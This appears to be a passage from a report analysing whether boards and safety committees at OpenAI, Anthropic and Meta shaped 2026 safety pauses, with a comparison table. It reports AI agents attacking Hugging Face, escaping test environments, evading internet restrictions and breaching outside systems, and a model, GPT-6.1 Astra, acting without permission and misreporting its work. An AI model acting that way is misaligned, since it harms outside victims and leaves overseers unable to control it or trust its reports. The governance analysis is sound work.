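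The committee may also lack the staff to find problems that management has missed. Kolter estimated that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company.

Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, also troubled the group. He called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that it is the company that ensures safety. Taylor was partly right, since the people who build the models have to manage the risk. But his description leaves out the foundation's job of checking whether they do.

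### Before the Hugging Face attack

The committee's record looks less impressive in the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' unauthorised message board in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

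A safety committee might usefully have questioned the decision to restart the tests. It isn't known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents or asked for its view. Staff may not have thought a server crash was serious enough to mention to directors, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. A committee can't be expected to react to something that employees haven't understood, but it can ask beforehand which kinds of incident they must report to it and how soon.

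### The August pause

OpenAI departed from its plans in response to the attack. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

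OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It says the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack.

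Altman announced the pause. He said it was in line with OpenAI's commitment to intervene when its models' capabilities outpace its ability to keep them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, later briefed reporters on Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments.

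Neither the August post nor OpenAI's September account of Astra mentions the board or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had said the committee would oversee the investigation of the attack, so the directors were probably discussing the subject at the time. But the attack alone is enough to explain why a company would stop its agents from running code.

Political pressure had also grown by the time of the announcement. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentions a threat of Senate action by Bernie Sanders. The pressure might have affected how OpenAI presented the pause or how long it lasted, but the first restrictions came directly after the attack.

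Some of the new rules leave no time to consult directors. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A board could insist on such a rule and later check whether staff followed it. This might reduce risk more than judging individual cases.

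### September and GPT-6.1 Astra

In early September Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. This followed resignations, public warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping from test environments (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because of demand for Astra. Slowing research could therefore have freed some capacity for paying customers, which makes the net cost of a slowdown harder to estimate.

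By 25 September OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around restrictions on internet access during a training run five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the company paused training after something had gone wrong.

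Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It made this decision after ordinary pre-launch tests, not in response to harm to an outside victim. The model had been days or weeks from release, according to *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, Reporter.gr's account of a Wall Street Journal report. It was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside services when that might be unsafe.

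Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting honestly on its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This doesn't prove that she made the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or someone he had designated would normally make it, and the committee could step in.

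OpenAI lost a new product just before its annual developer conference, where it competes with Anthropic for programmers' business. But executives could have made the same decision for commercial reasons. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and expected its future models to be more capable.

Toner, the former director, called it a good decision in a radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She also said there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and questioned whether companies in a race can be trusted to weigh the risks as the public would want.

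Also in September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he brings relevant expertise without owing duties to both organisations. Nothing published connects his appointment with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

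### Pauses at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic reported in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after discovering that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. As at OpenAI, the incidents are enough to explain the pause, and it is unclear what part Anthropic's directors played. The trust that elects most of them could have made them more willing to support a pause, but showing this would require evidence of what they said or did.

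Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns. He was implying that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and the example supported his argument that companies can manage the risk themselves. A Meta model had also gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, but that incident may not have caused the delay.

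Because Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, even a recorded vote by them would be weak evidence of their independent influence. A case in which they had persuaded him not to release a model he wanted to release would be more informative.

### Decisions that weakened a check

A fair test should also count cases where a board might have stopped a company from becoming less cautious. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

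There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful company pauses while its rivals continue, the public may end up with equally dangerous models from less careful developers. But the new policy removes the promise to pause when rivals are close behind, which is when a company has the most to lose by pausing and the promise matters most.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the board to approve changes, so if the company followed it, the directors approved the removal of the pledge. They may have questioned the removal for weeks and obtained concessions, or accepted management's draft unchanged. Either way, the approval requirement did not preserve the pledge.

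In another unfavourable case, one of OpenAI's experimental models accessed an Australian health database, and the company delayed telling the government that the model had reached files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early notice would have embarrassed OpenAI, but officials could have started checking for damage sooner.

It isn't clear when OpenAI's directors learned of this, but the board's oversight did not get Australia a prompt warning. If the directors knew and let the company wait, they are responsible for the delay. If they didn't know, the reporting system failed to alert them to a sensitive incident involving a foreign government.

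### Why silence is hard to interpret

No published vote or set of minutes shows what directors did about the 2026 pauses. Companies, even publicly listed ones, don't normally have to disclose such votes. Their filings cover who elects the directors and what risks investors face, but may never include a decision to postpone a model for three weeks.

Kolter's testimony is a good reason not to assume that a board did nothing just because no action has been made public. The public learned about his committee's two formal requests because Musk had sued OpenAI, and they could easily have remained private. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack might also make committee papers public if it gets far enough.

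A board's silence is also no reason to assume that it is working effectively in private. OpenAI has promised two attorneys general that its committee will oversee safety, so it has an obvious reason to mention the committee when a decision reflects well on it. It didn't do so in two detailed posts, which is slight evidence that the committee didn't drive the August pause. The evidence is no stronger because the posts were mostly about technical safeguards.

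A power to veto can also influence decisions without anyone using it. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a company $100 million. If the board's committee refuses after the company has prepared the launch, the company loses $300 million in wasted work and lost business. Let p be the chance that executives think the committee will refuse. Their expected gain from asking, in millions of dollars, is:

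100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p

In this example, executives can expect to gain from asking the committee for approval only if the chance of refusal is below 25%. If they think the chance is 40%, they won't ask, and the committee will never veto anything. If they think it is 10%, they will ask, and the committee will refuse about one request in ten if their estimate is right. If the chance is zero, they will always ask, and the committee will always agree. An outsider would therefore see no vetoes from either the strictest committee or the most compliant one.

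To tell these apart, someone would need to see the plans that executives abandoned before the committee met. Emails might show a manager adding a safeguard because "the committee won't accept this", or a launch date moving after the directors asked for more data. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed releases, and what the company told the committee about incidents. A list of dates, reasons and lengths of delay would answer much of the second and third questions without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

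### The cases compared

In this table, "unclear" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Case | Different from the plan? | Caused by a board or its committee? | Costly to the company? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | No, the test went ahead without the review | No | No known cost | Partly, from testimony |
| Dismissal of Altman, November 2023 | Yes, for five days | Yes, but staff and Microsoft helped to reverse it | Yes | Yes, though the reasons are disputed |
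| Two formal delays at OpenAI, before May 2026 | Yes | Yes, according to the committee's chair | Unclear | Partly, from his testimony |
| Restart of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, July 2026 | No | No sign of intervention | No cost from stopping, because the tests resumed | Partly, from OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes | Unclear; the Hugging Face attack came first | Yes, according to OpenAI | Partly |
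| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | Unclear; incidents came first | Probably | Partly |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Unclear; the head of safety systems explained it | Yes, but the model also had commercial faults | The cancelled release, but not the test results |
| Anthropic's pause of training environments | Yes | Unclear; incidents came first | Probably | Mostly from Anthropic's account |
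| Meta's delay of a Muse model | Yes, according to Zuckerberg | Unclear, and he controls the board | Unclear | Mostly from his account |
| Removal of Anthropic's pause pledge | Yes, the company loosened its policy | Board approval was required, but its influence is unclear | No, it made a future pause less likely | The policy, but not the directors' discussion |
| Delay in telling Australia about Medicare files | Unclear | Unclear | The delay postponed the embarrassment | The delay, but not what directors knew |
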